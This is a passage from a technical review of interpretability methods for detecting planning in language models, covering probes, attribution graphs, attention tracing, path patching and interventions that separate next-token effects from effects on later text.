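The accuracy of the animal and correctness probes was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as the model planning, then working locally, word by word, then returning to the plan. But the dip does not show that the plan has lapsed, because the model can retrieve it from the cache at later positions without copying it into every state.

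In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph itself. They took the states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways. In the first, they copied the states, at all layers, into an otherwise empty context and let the model generate text. In the second, they used a linear map, trained on texts the model had generated, to predict a summary vector that another program could turn back into text. They measured how similar the result was to the real next paragraph, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

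| What produced the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 |
| Copied states | 0.43 |
| Empty context plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| The model with the full earlier text | 0.82 |

The states at the blank line are thus about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. They convey the topic better than the details. The linear map's text was in at least a related field 76% of the time, compared with 51% when the model had the first ten tokens, but only 3% of its texts shared details with some supporting facts. An attempt to decode an outline of a whole document from the end of the prompt worked poorly except for the general subject.

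Of these baselines, only the full model had access to the earlier text. The next paragraph of an article about volcanoes is usually about volcanoes, so a decoder that recovered only the current topic would easily beat an empty context. Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this with texts that change topic. In 20 such texts written by Gemma 2 9B, similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans mostly for the paragraph it is about to write. However, a state copied from the middle of the first paragraph will make the model continue that paragraph, so this method would probably miss any plan for the second one that the state also contained.

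### Measuring shared information without a probe

Probe scores at different distances are hard to compare, partly because some targets are easier than others. A probe that has to predict a constant will always be right, even if the activations contain nothing relevant. For this reason, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training anything to predict the future. They compressed all the states from the prompt below the last layer into one of 256 codes, and the final state at each later token into one of 64. The networks that did this learned only to reconstruct the states they were given. The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their *mutual information*:

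*sum over all pairs of codes of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]*

This is zero if the two codes are independent, and larger the more one code reveals about the other.

The results depended on the task. Small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar had short horizons, with mutual information falling to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. Other models learned to find a path through a network of numbered points. The prompt lists the links in random order, and the model has to write a path from point 1 to point 2, with two points in between in the short version and four in the long one. In these models, the mutual information stayed high for later steps. In the short version, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first.

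Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but the model could also just be looking up the neighbours of point 2. In the short version, point 2 has only two neighbours, while point 1 has at least four, so that lookup would give it a lot of information about the second intermediate point without its having worked out a path.

Their other test is harder to explain in this way. Each network contained two correct paths that shared no intermediate points, and at least one decoy that started at point 1 but never reached point 2. When the model wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much the prompt's code revealed about the other correct path compared with a decoy. In models trained on next-token prediction, the ratio was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. The states therefore distinguish correct paths from decoys, including correct paths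 that the model never writes.

This approach compresses as many as 590,000 numbers into one of 256 codes, which discards nearly all the information in them. Low mutual information may therefore mean only that the code left something out. Mutual information also cannot show that the model uses the information being measured.

### Predictable without a plan

The main problem with inferring a plan from a probe is that the probe may predict later tokens the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a sequence such as 0, 2, 4, 6 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but the model needs no plan to produce them because it can work out each number from the one before. A word-frequency baseline would not reveal this problem, because it ignores the preceding text.

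More generally, the text a model has read entirely determines its states, so they cannot contain information about the future that the text lacks. If the model always picks its most probable token, as in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the prompt fixes the whole response, so we should expect the states to contain information about that response in some form. A probe can only show that the model has put this information into a form that a simple predictor can use.

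Researchers can test whether a probe finds more than can be predicted from the text by training a second predictor on the text alone. For some properties, the second predictor is nearly as accurate. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a model's answer would be correct at most 3 percentage points better than the best prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise. One of those baselines used the question's category, which explains most of the variation in correctness. The probe did better at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, beating a classifier based on the prompt's words by 7.4 points. Predicting length can be as uninformative as predicting correctness, since in one of the reasoning tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, the solution's length is roughly proportional to the input's.

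*Why2Speak* (2026) applied the same check to models deciding whether to intervene. Before a model wrote out its reasoning, probes predicted its decision only modestly better than the prompt's words did. The probes did much better after the model had written its reasoning, but that text may itself have revealed the decision.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough comparison. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. In every model, the probes did better than always guessing the same label for at least four events ahead.

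Jung and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on *embeddings* of the story so far, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent the text's meaning. The probes predicted the next event better than both main types of embedding, beating the better one by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had no reliable advantage from the second event onwards. A story about a quarrel makes a reconciliation likely, and any good summary of the story would reflect that.

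The lead for the next event suggests that the states make something about that event easier to read than a general summary of the story does. Even this lead does not prove that the text lacked the information, since a better text-based predictor might match it.

A probe may also learn to make the prediction itself. From a state that contains only the word "Madison", it could learn that "Garden" often comes two words later. The prediction would then come from what the probe has memorised, not from anything the model has computed about later text. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to measure this risk. They give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model's states shouldn't encode these labels, so a probe that does well must have memorised them. If a probe is much better at the real task than at the control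 task, memorisation is less likely to explain its success. This check doesn't help with the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, where the states do contain the information but the model needn't have planned anything.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model uses what a probe finds. They repeated the animal experiment of Dong and colleagues with 1,000 opening sentences from TinyStories, keeping only stories with one of the four most common animals, but took all activations from the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Guessing at random among four equally common animals would score about 0.25.

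They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the states at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, at every layer. If those states determined the model's choice of animal, the second prompt's animal should now appear. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in more than 70% the animal did not change.

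This shows that the information at the last token rarely determines the animal. It does not rule out a plan elsewhere, because the original opening sentence was still in the cache and the model could use it to choose the same animal again. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that this task requires a plan. The models wrote phrases like "a small, curious fox", and nearly any animal can be small and curious, so a model could choose the animal just before naming it.

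The event study also shows that a good probe does not guarantee control over the text. Jung and colleagues turned their probe for relationship events into a steering vector and applied it at every token. In one model, OLMo, adding the vector raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma, which had the highest probe scores overall, either adding or subtracting the vector at high strengths lowered the share and often ruined the text. Even OLMo's result does not show that the model normally uses the probe's direction, because changing the activations at every token can alter a story in many ways.

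### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe beats a good text-based predictor and does poorly on a control task, the model has probably computed something about later text and put it into an accessible form at the probed position. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the model has not done this, because the information may be spread over several positions, reading it may require a more complex probe, or there may have been too little training data.

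A probe's score does not measure whether a state affects the next token, because researchers calculate it only from the state and some later text. In the two-coordinate example, a probe could read the 3 that favours "night" later, although that number has no effect on the choice between "the" and "a". The choice between "a" and "an", however, depends on the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the Future Lens method at the point where a model makes this choice. In late layers, the probe's top five predictions agreed with the model's own prediction of the following word up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for matched random tokens. A probe could score equally well in both cases, even though the later word affects the next token only in the choice between "a" and "an".

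Inspecting the probe's weights would not settle the matter either, because higher layers can still turn a dark direction into a visible one.

In the path-finding experiments of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, every answer starts with point 1, so the model can predict the first token after the prompt without any information about the path. Any path information in its states at that point is therefore useful only for later tokens. The next token is seldom this certain in ordinary text, so researchers have to change the state and measure the effect on predictions of both the next token and later tokens.

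## What do methods centred on the next token miss?

Most tools for explaining a language model's output start from one predicted token and work backwards. If a computation has no effect on that token, the tool gives it a score near zero or leaves it out. Some tools can analyse only the token that comes immediately after a given position, while others work equally well on a later token if the researcher knows which one to choose.

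### Reading a state through the unembedding

The *logit lens* treats the state after a middle layer as if it were the final one and converts it straight into token probabilities. *Direct logit attribution* does something similar with only the part of the state that one layer or attention head added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes both, and in words the formulas are:

*logit lens = softmax(normalised state after a layer × unembedding)*

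*direct logit attribution = what one component added × unembedding*

In the two-coordinate example, direct logit attribution assigns the whole preference for "the" to the 2. It assigns nothing to the 3, which later favours "night", because the unembedding does not respond to the 3. For the same reason, both methods barely detect the dark directions that Kuleshova and colleagues swapped, even though the swap ruined the model's copying.

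Both methods also ignore what higher layers do with a state at the same position. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". The model's features for "4 + 5" push towards saying "9", but they also feed other features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. The unembedding could reveal at most the push towards "9", which is not the model's answer.

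Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, extend the logit lens to include these higher layers. They calculate how much each logit would change if a feature became slightly more active. Every attention or feedforward block above the feature passes the change on and adds a response of its own. For a small change, that response is a matrix J, the block's Jacobian, multiplied by the change. With I as the matrix that leaves a vector as it is, this gives

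*change in logits = unembedding × (I + J of the last block) × … × (I + J of the next block) × feature direction*

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path from the feature to the output. The logit lens keeps only the path that takes I at every block.

Lee and colleagues tested this on four small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They forced a feature to be active and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the next-token ranking. On average, the 25 tokens Query Lens had listed for the feature included 9% to 15% of these, compared with 6% to 13% for the logit lens. That is at most about four tokens out of 25, so neither method predicts a feature's effect well. Query Lens helped most in early layers. On Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, it scored 4.6% at layer 7 and the logit lens scored 1.0%. At layer 22, Query Lens scored 15.6% and the logit lens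 18.3%. Lee and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, because the Jacobians vary from one text to another and there is little indirect effect left for them to capture near the output.

Query Lens also misses effects on later tokens, because its formula follows the residual stream at one position up to that position's logits and has no separate terms for later positions. In the two-coordinate example, it would still give the 3 a score of zero, because the remaining layers at that position leave both numbers unchanged. The Jacobian lens, a related readout, includes effects on later positions as well.

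### Scoring by one answer

Activation patching can measure effects at any position, but researchers have to decide which output to measure. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, describe the usual arrangement. The model runs on a clean prompt, which it completes correctly, and on a corrupted prompt that leads it to a wrong answer. The researchers then patch one component at a time from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure the change in

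*logit of the right answer − logit of the wrong answer*

In one task used by Draye and colleagues, the prompt is a string of 18 letters followed by the same string without its last letter, "S". The researchers rank the model's components by score and look for the smallest set that preserves 90% of the model's preference for "S". This can find computation done many tokens earlier, as long as it helps produce the "S". A component that only stored something for the text after the "S" would score zero, and the researchers would leave it out. Path patching, which restricts the change to a chosen route through the model, also depends on which answer the researchers choose to measure.

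The problem is worse when researchers use next-token effects to choose which features to study. The 3 would rank last, below features that make "the" more likely by a hundredth of a per cent. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise a similar habit, which they call *locality bias*. Researchers usually label a feature from the tokens where it is most active and the tokens the logit lens lists for it, although its main effect may be on much later text.

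To see how common such effects are, Arora and colleagues examined every prediction that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made in 100 web documents. In each layer, they found the neuron (a single unit of a feedforward block) that contributed most to the correct token's logit. In the lowest layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. In higher layers, it was more often at the current position, which fits the evidence that preparation happens mainly in the lower and middle layers.

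The result is less striking than it sounds, because there can be more than a hundred earlier positions and only one current position. A neuron at an earlier position would therefore often come first even if each one had only a modest chance. That neuron may also have helped predict its own next token, which would make it a breadcrumb. Still, the result shows that a description based only on a neuron's immediate surroundings often omits something the model uses.

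### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* maps the features that led to one output token on one prompt. It covers many layers and positions, so it can reveal intermediate steps that the logit lens misses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They first train a *transcoder* to replace the model's feedforward blocks. Its units serve as features. Each feature reads the state at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder learns to reproduce the real blocks' outputs with as few active features as possible. This training does not favour features that affect the next token, so any bias towards them comes from a later step.

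The researchers then choose a prompt and correct the transcoder's mistakes on it by adding *error nodes*, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors fixed at the values they had in the real run. With these fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear, and Ameisen and colleagues can calculate it as

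*edge = activity of the first feature × combined strength of the linear paths to the second*

These paths run up through the layers at one position or through attention heads to later positions. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it.

Next, the researchers choose an output token and trace the edges back from its logit. They remove whatever contributes little to that logit, either directly or through other features. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar features by hand.

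The last step is to suppress or strengthen features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This is necessary because a transcoder may compute the same output differently from the model. Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the real model on only 50% of test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues write that graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

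### Choosing a later token as the root

The graph's *root* is the token where tracing starts. In the two-coordinate example, a later head puts half its attention on the position with the 3, so the edge from the 3 to the logit of "night" is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A graph rooted at "night" would include this edge, but one rooted at "the" would not include the 3, because no path leads from the 3 to that output.

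Researchers can therefore find computation that prepares for a later token by rooting the graph at that token. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet, where a graph rooted at the last word led back to features for that word at the preceding line break. In their graphs, features often appeared in every layer at the last position but only in the lower layers at earlier positions, so much of the computation for a token seems to happen at the position that predicts it, after attention has brought in the needed information.

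This works well if there is an obvious token to explain, such as a rhyme, but less well if the effect is spread over a long text. The sales assistant's aim of promoting the expensive contract might slightly change the wording of fifty sentences without determining any one token, so pruning could remove the aim from every graph. If the customer leaves before the conversation turns to contracts, there may be no suitable token to explain.

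A graph rooted at a later token also includes only the cache route. It describes a single run over existing text, and no edges lead into the tokens of that text. Suppose an early state made the model write "however", and "however" then changed how the paragraph ended. The graph would trace the ending back to "however" but omit the early state's influence on the choice of that word.

A feature in the later graph may also have affected the next token at its own position. To check, researchers would have to build a second graph rooted at that token. Even if the feature were missing from the second graph, pruning might have removed a small effect.

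### Rooting a graph at a probe

If no output token is suitable, researchers can root the graph at an internal state instead. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and then describes what the platform did about it. A model may correctly continue with "removed", and a graph rooted at that word need not explain how the model recognised the message as toxic. Palit and colleagues therefore replace the output logit with the score of a linear probe for toxicity:

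*score = probe direction · state at the chosen layer and position*

The rest of the procedure stays the same. They call this *Concept-Targeted Attribution*.

For each prompt, they built one graph rooted at the probe and another rooted at the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, and recorded the probe's score and how often the model's most likely token changed. The table shows the results for two of the four concepts they tested.

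| Model and concept | Original score | Without features found only in the probe's graph | Without features found only in the token's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (token changed in 0%) | 101.8 (100%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

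The separation is clear for toxicity. A graph rooted at the next token would have left out features that account for more than half of Gemma's toxicity score. The separation is weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, and in Llama, removing the probe's features had no effect on either measure.

The next token was stable partly because Palit and colleagues removed features that its graph had already left out as unimportant. They also counted only changes in the most likely token, which could miss sizeable shifts in probability. They did not measure effects on later text, so the toxicity features might influence it or might never be used.

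The method can in principle explain any probe, including the look-ahead probes that predict later words or the length of an answer. The resulting graph would show how the model computed the information, which the probe's accuracy does not show. But someone still has to choose the property and train a probe for it. If the model never uses the information the probe reads, the graph will explain something that has no effect on behaviour.

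### Why does a head attend where it does?

The other major gap in attribution graphs comes from holding the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs show which information moves between positions, but "not why the model moved that information". Suppose that in the two-coordinate example a third number in the earlier state causes the later head to put half its attention there. Without this number, the head would attend elsewhere and "night" would become less likely. The graph attributes none of this effect to the number, because it treats the weight of 0.5 as a constant.

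A model can prepare for later text by storing content in a position's values or by using the position's keys to mark it as relevant. Standard attribution graphs trace the stored content but not the marking.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this explains why the word "National" has so little influence in their graph of an 18-layer model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They think the word acts mainly by changing where attention heads look. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of the French word "petit". Their graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but the crucial influence of the "opposite" features seemed to pass through the attention weights. They call this interaction "invisible to our current approach".

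Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to make it visible. Before softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the later position's query and the earlier position's key. If researchers write the states behind both as sums of features, the score also splits into a sum:

*score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activity × key feature's activity × how strongly the head matches the two)*

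The full formula also has terms for constants and for the parts of the states that the features do not capture. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. They draw edges only between neighbouring layers because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. As a result, the connections through feedforward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

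With this method, the researchers could explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the prompt. The new analysis found "correct answer" features on the text of option B, "1945", and attention heads that attend to positions with these features. When they suppressed the features at option B and added them at another option, changing only the key side of attention, the model's answer shifted accordingly.

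This is a good example of computation that serves later text, because the "correct answer" features are active inside the prompt and can affect the answer only through the cache. The experiment does not show whether they also change the unused predictions at their own positions. Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information arriving from other positions.

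In the French example, suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" (large) much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" (small) and its synonyms instead. This supports the earlier suspicion that those features work by changing where heads attend.

However, the method explains attention scores, and softmax turns scores into weights by comparing all the positions, so a head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can see such effects in their data but have to look for them by hand. Their interventions also had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

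Other researchers are working on the same gap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from readable features and reports how much of each score remains unexplained. A team at Fudan University has added interpretable attention nodes to attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes such graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B. These methods explain more of the path back from a token, but researchers still have to choose the right token to start from.

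### Training a model to attend less

Draye and colleagues instead changed the model so that there was less attention to explain. They gave every possible link between two positions a gate that could be open or closed, then trained existing models to keep as few gates open as possible without raising the prediction loss above a set target. Afterwards, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, which originally had a loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, which originally had a loss of 2.25.

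In the sparser models, the smallest sets of components that explained 90% of a preference had up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. In attribution graphs, an edge that had depended on dozens of attention components now depended on only a few, which made it easier to identify the heads responsible.

But an explanation of the sparser model may not apply to the original, especially if it concerns preparation. The training limits only the average loss, which rare cases barely affect, so it could remove links that matter a lot for an occasional planned rhyme. Draye and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on passages of only 64 tokens, so nothing in that training rewarded keeping longer links.

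## How can an experiment isolate an effect on later tokens?

To test whether a state affects later text rather than the next token, researchers can change the state and measure how the model's predictions change at that position and at each later one. They need both measurements because a state that affects later predictions may affect the next token just as much, and a state that doesn't affect the next token may not affect later ones either.

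A common measure of the change is the *KL divergence*. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the change, then

*divergence = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)*

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. In the two-coordinate state (2, 3), erasing the 3 produces a divergence of 0 at the position where it is erased and 0.27 nats at the later position, where the probability of "night" falls from 62% to 27%. Erasing the 2 produces a divergence of 0.33 nats at the position where it is erased and 0 at the later one, as long as the words in between stay the same.

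### Fixed text and free text

When researchers run the model over existing text, the tokens are fixed, so changing a state can affect later predictions only by the cache route. The change can also act by the text route if the model writes the continuation itself, and researchers then measure the total effect of both routes.

Keeping the text fixed can hide an effect, because the model wrote that text under the influence of the original state. If the second line of a couplet reads "and hoped that dawn would end the", the model can predict "night" from the words alone, so erasing a plan for "night" may make little difference.

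In free text, two sampled continuations soon diverge even without an intervention, so comparing them token by token can't isolate the intervention's effect. Researchers instead sample many continuations with and without the intervention and compare a property of the whole text, such as its rhyme, final answer or length.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses both approaches to study written reasoning. Resampling the text gives the total effect of one sentence on later ones. The fixed-text version blocks attention to the sentence in every head and layer, then scores the effect on a later sentence as the average log divergence at its tokens. This assumes that the model still behaves normally with a sentence blocked, so the study checks the scores against resampling.

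*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that these scores measure how the whole distribution changes at a sentence's position, which need not show how the sentence the model actually wrote was affected. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used the scores to predict which steps in a model's reasoning build on which earlier ones, and they did not do significantly better than picking the nearest steps. The links used to check these predictions were based on the meaning of the text, so the scores could disagree with them and still be right about the model. But nearby text tends to have larger effects whatever it contains, so a fair control would change something else at the same distance.

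### Why does "Okay" lead to longer reasoning?

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined the two routes in three small open models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. These models' reasoning tends to be much longer when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it begins with "First" or "To". The difference remains when the researchers force the models to use each opening on the same questions.

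The opening might affect later tokens only through the text in between, by leading to chattier sentences. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the first token of existing reasoning, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of extra reasoning tokens the models wrote for school mathematics problems.

| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" |
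|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

The next 199 tokens were identical, so only the cache could have carried the difference to the end of that span. The model then generated text freely, so the figures also include any effects of the newly generated words.

The edited text is a little odd. One example now begins "First, so I need to figure out", which the model would be unlikely to write itself. But oddness alone would not explain why the opposite replacement made the reasoning longer, from 48 to 510 further tokens in the smallest model and from 43 to 75 in Qwen 7B. Accuracy also fell only slightly, by at most about three percentage points in the experiments in the table. The effect was much weaker on programming problems, where reasoning was only 5% to 13% shorter.

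Liu and colleagues then measured how much the opening affected predictions at each later position. They kept the rest of the text fixed and compared the next-token predictions under "First" and "Okay", using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. Attention heads at these positions also tended to attend more to the first token.

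To weaken the cache route, the researchers stopped every head at the sensitive positions from attending to the first token. On the mathematics problems, this reduced the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking every third position instead affected more positions but reduced the difference less.

In the other intervention, they left attention unchanged but sampled the next token at the sensitive positions from the probabilities the model would have produced with the other opening. Reasoning that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and reasoning that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter.

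Together these results suggest that the opening changes the model's word choices at a few later positions through the cache, and that those words then change the rest of the text. The second intervention was almost bound to have some effect, because replacing the probabilities at every position would have made the model write exactly as it does after the other opening, and the researchers chose the positions where the two predictions differed most. The more informative result is that they needed to replace the probabilities at only about 1% to 24% of positions.

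Neither intervention identifies a single position responsible for the effect. Blocking attention to the first token does not remove information that later tokens have already copied from it, which may explain the remaining difference in length. In two of the three models, blocking every third position worked better on programming problems than targeting the sensitive positions.

The opening is a visible token that also affects the words right after it, so this is not a case of hidden preparation. Researchers could test for hidden preparation with the same design by changing an internal state and leaving the token in place.

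### Following one route with path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a state and lets the effects spread along every path through the model, while *path patching* restricts them to one path. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method tests whether one attention head, the sender, directly affects a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final state.

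1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt. Hold every other head's output at its original value, but let the feedforward blocks and normalisation recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure how the answer changes.

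Holding the other heads fixed in the second step excludes routes to the receiver that pass through them. The receiver can be a query or a key, so path patching can also detect influences on where a head attends, which standard attribution graphs leave out.

One of the routes Wang and colleagues found carries information from one position to a later one. At the second "John", four heads record that the name has already occurred. At the last word, other heads use this record to steer attention away from "John", so that the name-copying heads copy "Mary". The researchers scored only the final answer, so the experiment does not show whether the record also affects the prediction right after "John".

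Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They treat the network as if every route from input to output had its own copy of the input. The routes that supposedly matter get the original text, and the others get a second text. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They score it by

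*proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis / average change if no route mattered)*

They applied this to the copying mechanism in the "Ada Lovelace" example, using a transformer with two attention layers. The simplest account, in which one head records the preceding token and two others use that record, explained only 28% of what those two heads contributed. Adding other routes, including some that carry several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5%. One of the heads also tended to repeat words that had appeared anywhere earlier in the text. A route that explains a simple example may be a small part of what the same heads do in ordinary text.

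To study planning, Ma and Rui use a two-stage version that tests whether chosen heads carry information from an early position to a later one. Each prompt contains the first line of a couplet, which ends in a word such as "fright". In the first stage, they replace the state at that word with one from a prompt ending in "fear" and record the chosen heads' outputs at the line break. In the second, they restore the original state at "fright", insert only the recorded outputs at the line break, and let the model write the second line. If that line rhymes with "fear", information about the rhyme must have passed through those heads' outputs at the line break.

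In Gemma 3 27B, intervening on five heads had about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the line break. How the rhyme information reaches these heads is less certain than how it leaves them. Other components recompute during the first stage, so a head's recorded output can include rhyme information that arrived through the comma between the two positions or through a lower head. Holding the other heads fixed, as Wang and colleagues did, would rule out the path through a lower head.

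### Inserting a state and blocking it

Inserting a state tests whether it is sufficient to redirect the text. Removing the state, or blocking attention to it, tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and a state can pass either test while failing the other.

For example, when Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one head that normally made the right answer less likely now made it slightly more likely. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 learned these backups because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they did not test this explanation.

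Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which identical components decide an output by majority vote. Any majority of them is sufficient, so an explanation that includes only a majority gets a perfect score even though it omits the rest. No single component is necessary if the vote is not close.

A model is especially likely to have a backup route to later text, because the cache keeps the original words. If researchers block attention to a plan at the line break, an attention head at a later token can still use "fright" to find a rhyme. The rhyme's survival would therefore not show that the model normally ignores the plan. Blocking attention to both positions would break the rhyme more reliably, but researchers could not then tell which position the model had been using.

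Insertion, by contrast, can make a state seem more important than it normally is. An inserted state may be stronger or clearer than anything the model normally produces there, and later heads may respond to it even though they usually get the same information elsewhere. Ma and Rui acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether the model reads the rhyme at the line break in normal writing or is affected by it only when someone inserts it.

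Both tests can also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which researchers call *off-distribution*. Setting a head's output to zero can do this, because later parts of the network may rely on the output's usual average value. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced outputs with averages over prompts with the same sentence structure but different names. This removes information about the names and keeps the grammar.

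Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that an experiment's result can depend on what replaces a component's original input. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it completes with another number about 88% of the time. When they added noise to the input of one head, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they instead gave the head the input from a prompt with a different number, the rate stayed at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that the text contains a number, which the noise disrupted but the different number did not.

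For planning, a matched replacement would come from a first line that differs only in its rhyme. Ma and Rui's prompt pairs are close to this. At the last word of the first line, they also tried inserting a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the target rhyme more than occasionally, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect at that position. Even a matched state can clash with the rest of the cache, though, because a state from a "fear" prompt sits among positions that still contain "fright".

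### A ratio of later effects to the next-token effect

Rofin and colleagues combine the two measurements into one number per feature. They remove a feature w at one position, keep the text fixed, and calculate

*Q(w) = sum of the divergences at later tokens / divergence at the next token*

Q is high when the feature mainly affects later tokens and low when it mainly affects the next one. These invented figures cover the next token and four tokens after it.

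| Feature | Next token | Later tokens | Sum of later | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40 | 40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40 | 1 |
| D | 0.00001 | 0.0001 at each | 0.0004 | 40 |

The two divergences are more informative than their ratio, Q. B and C affect later text equally, but C has a much lower Q because it also affects the next token. B and D have the same Q, although D has almost no effect. For the 3 in the two-coordinate example, the denominator is zero, so Q is undefined.

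Rofin and colleagues derive Q from their split of the training gradient, as an estimate of the pre-cached part relative to the direct part. Both parts pass through the state at the feature's position. Suppose a matrix M describes how small changes to the weights move that state. The influence of each part on the feature is then

*influence = (change to the feature) · M × Mᵀ × (slope of the loss with respect to the state)*

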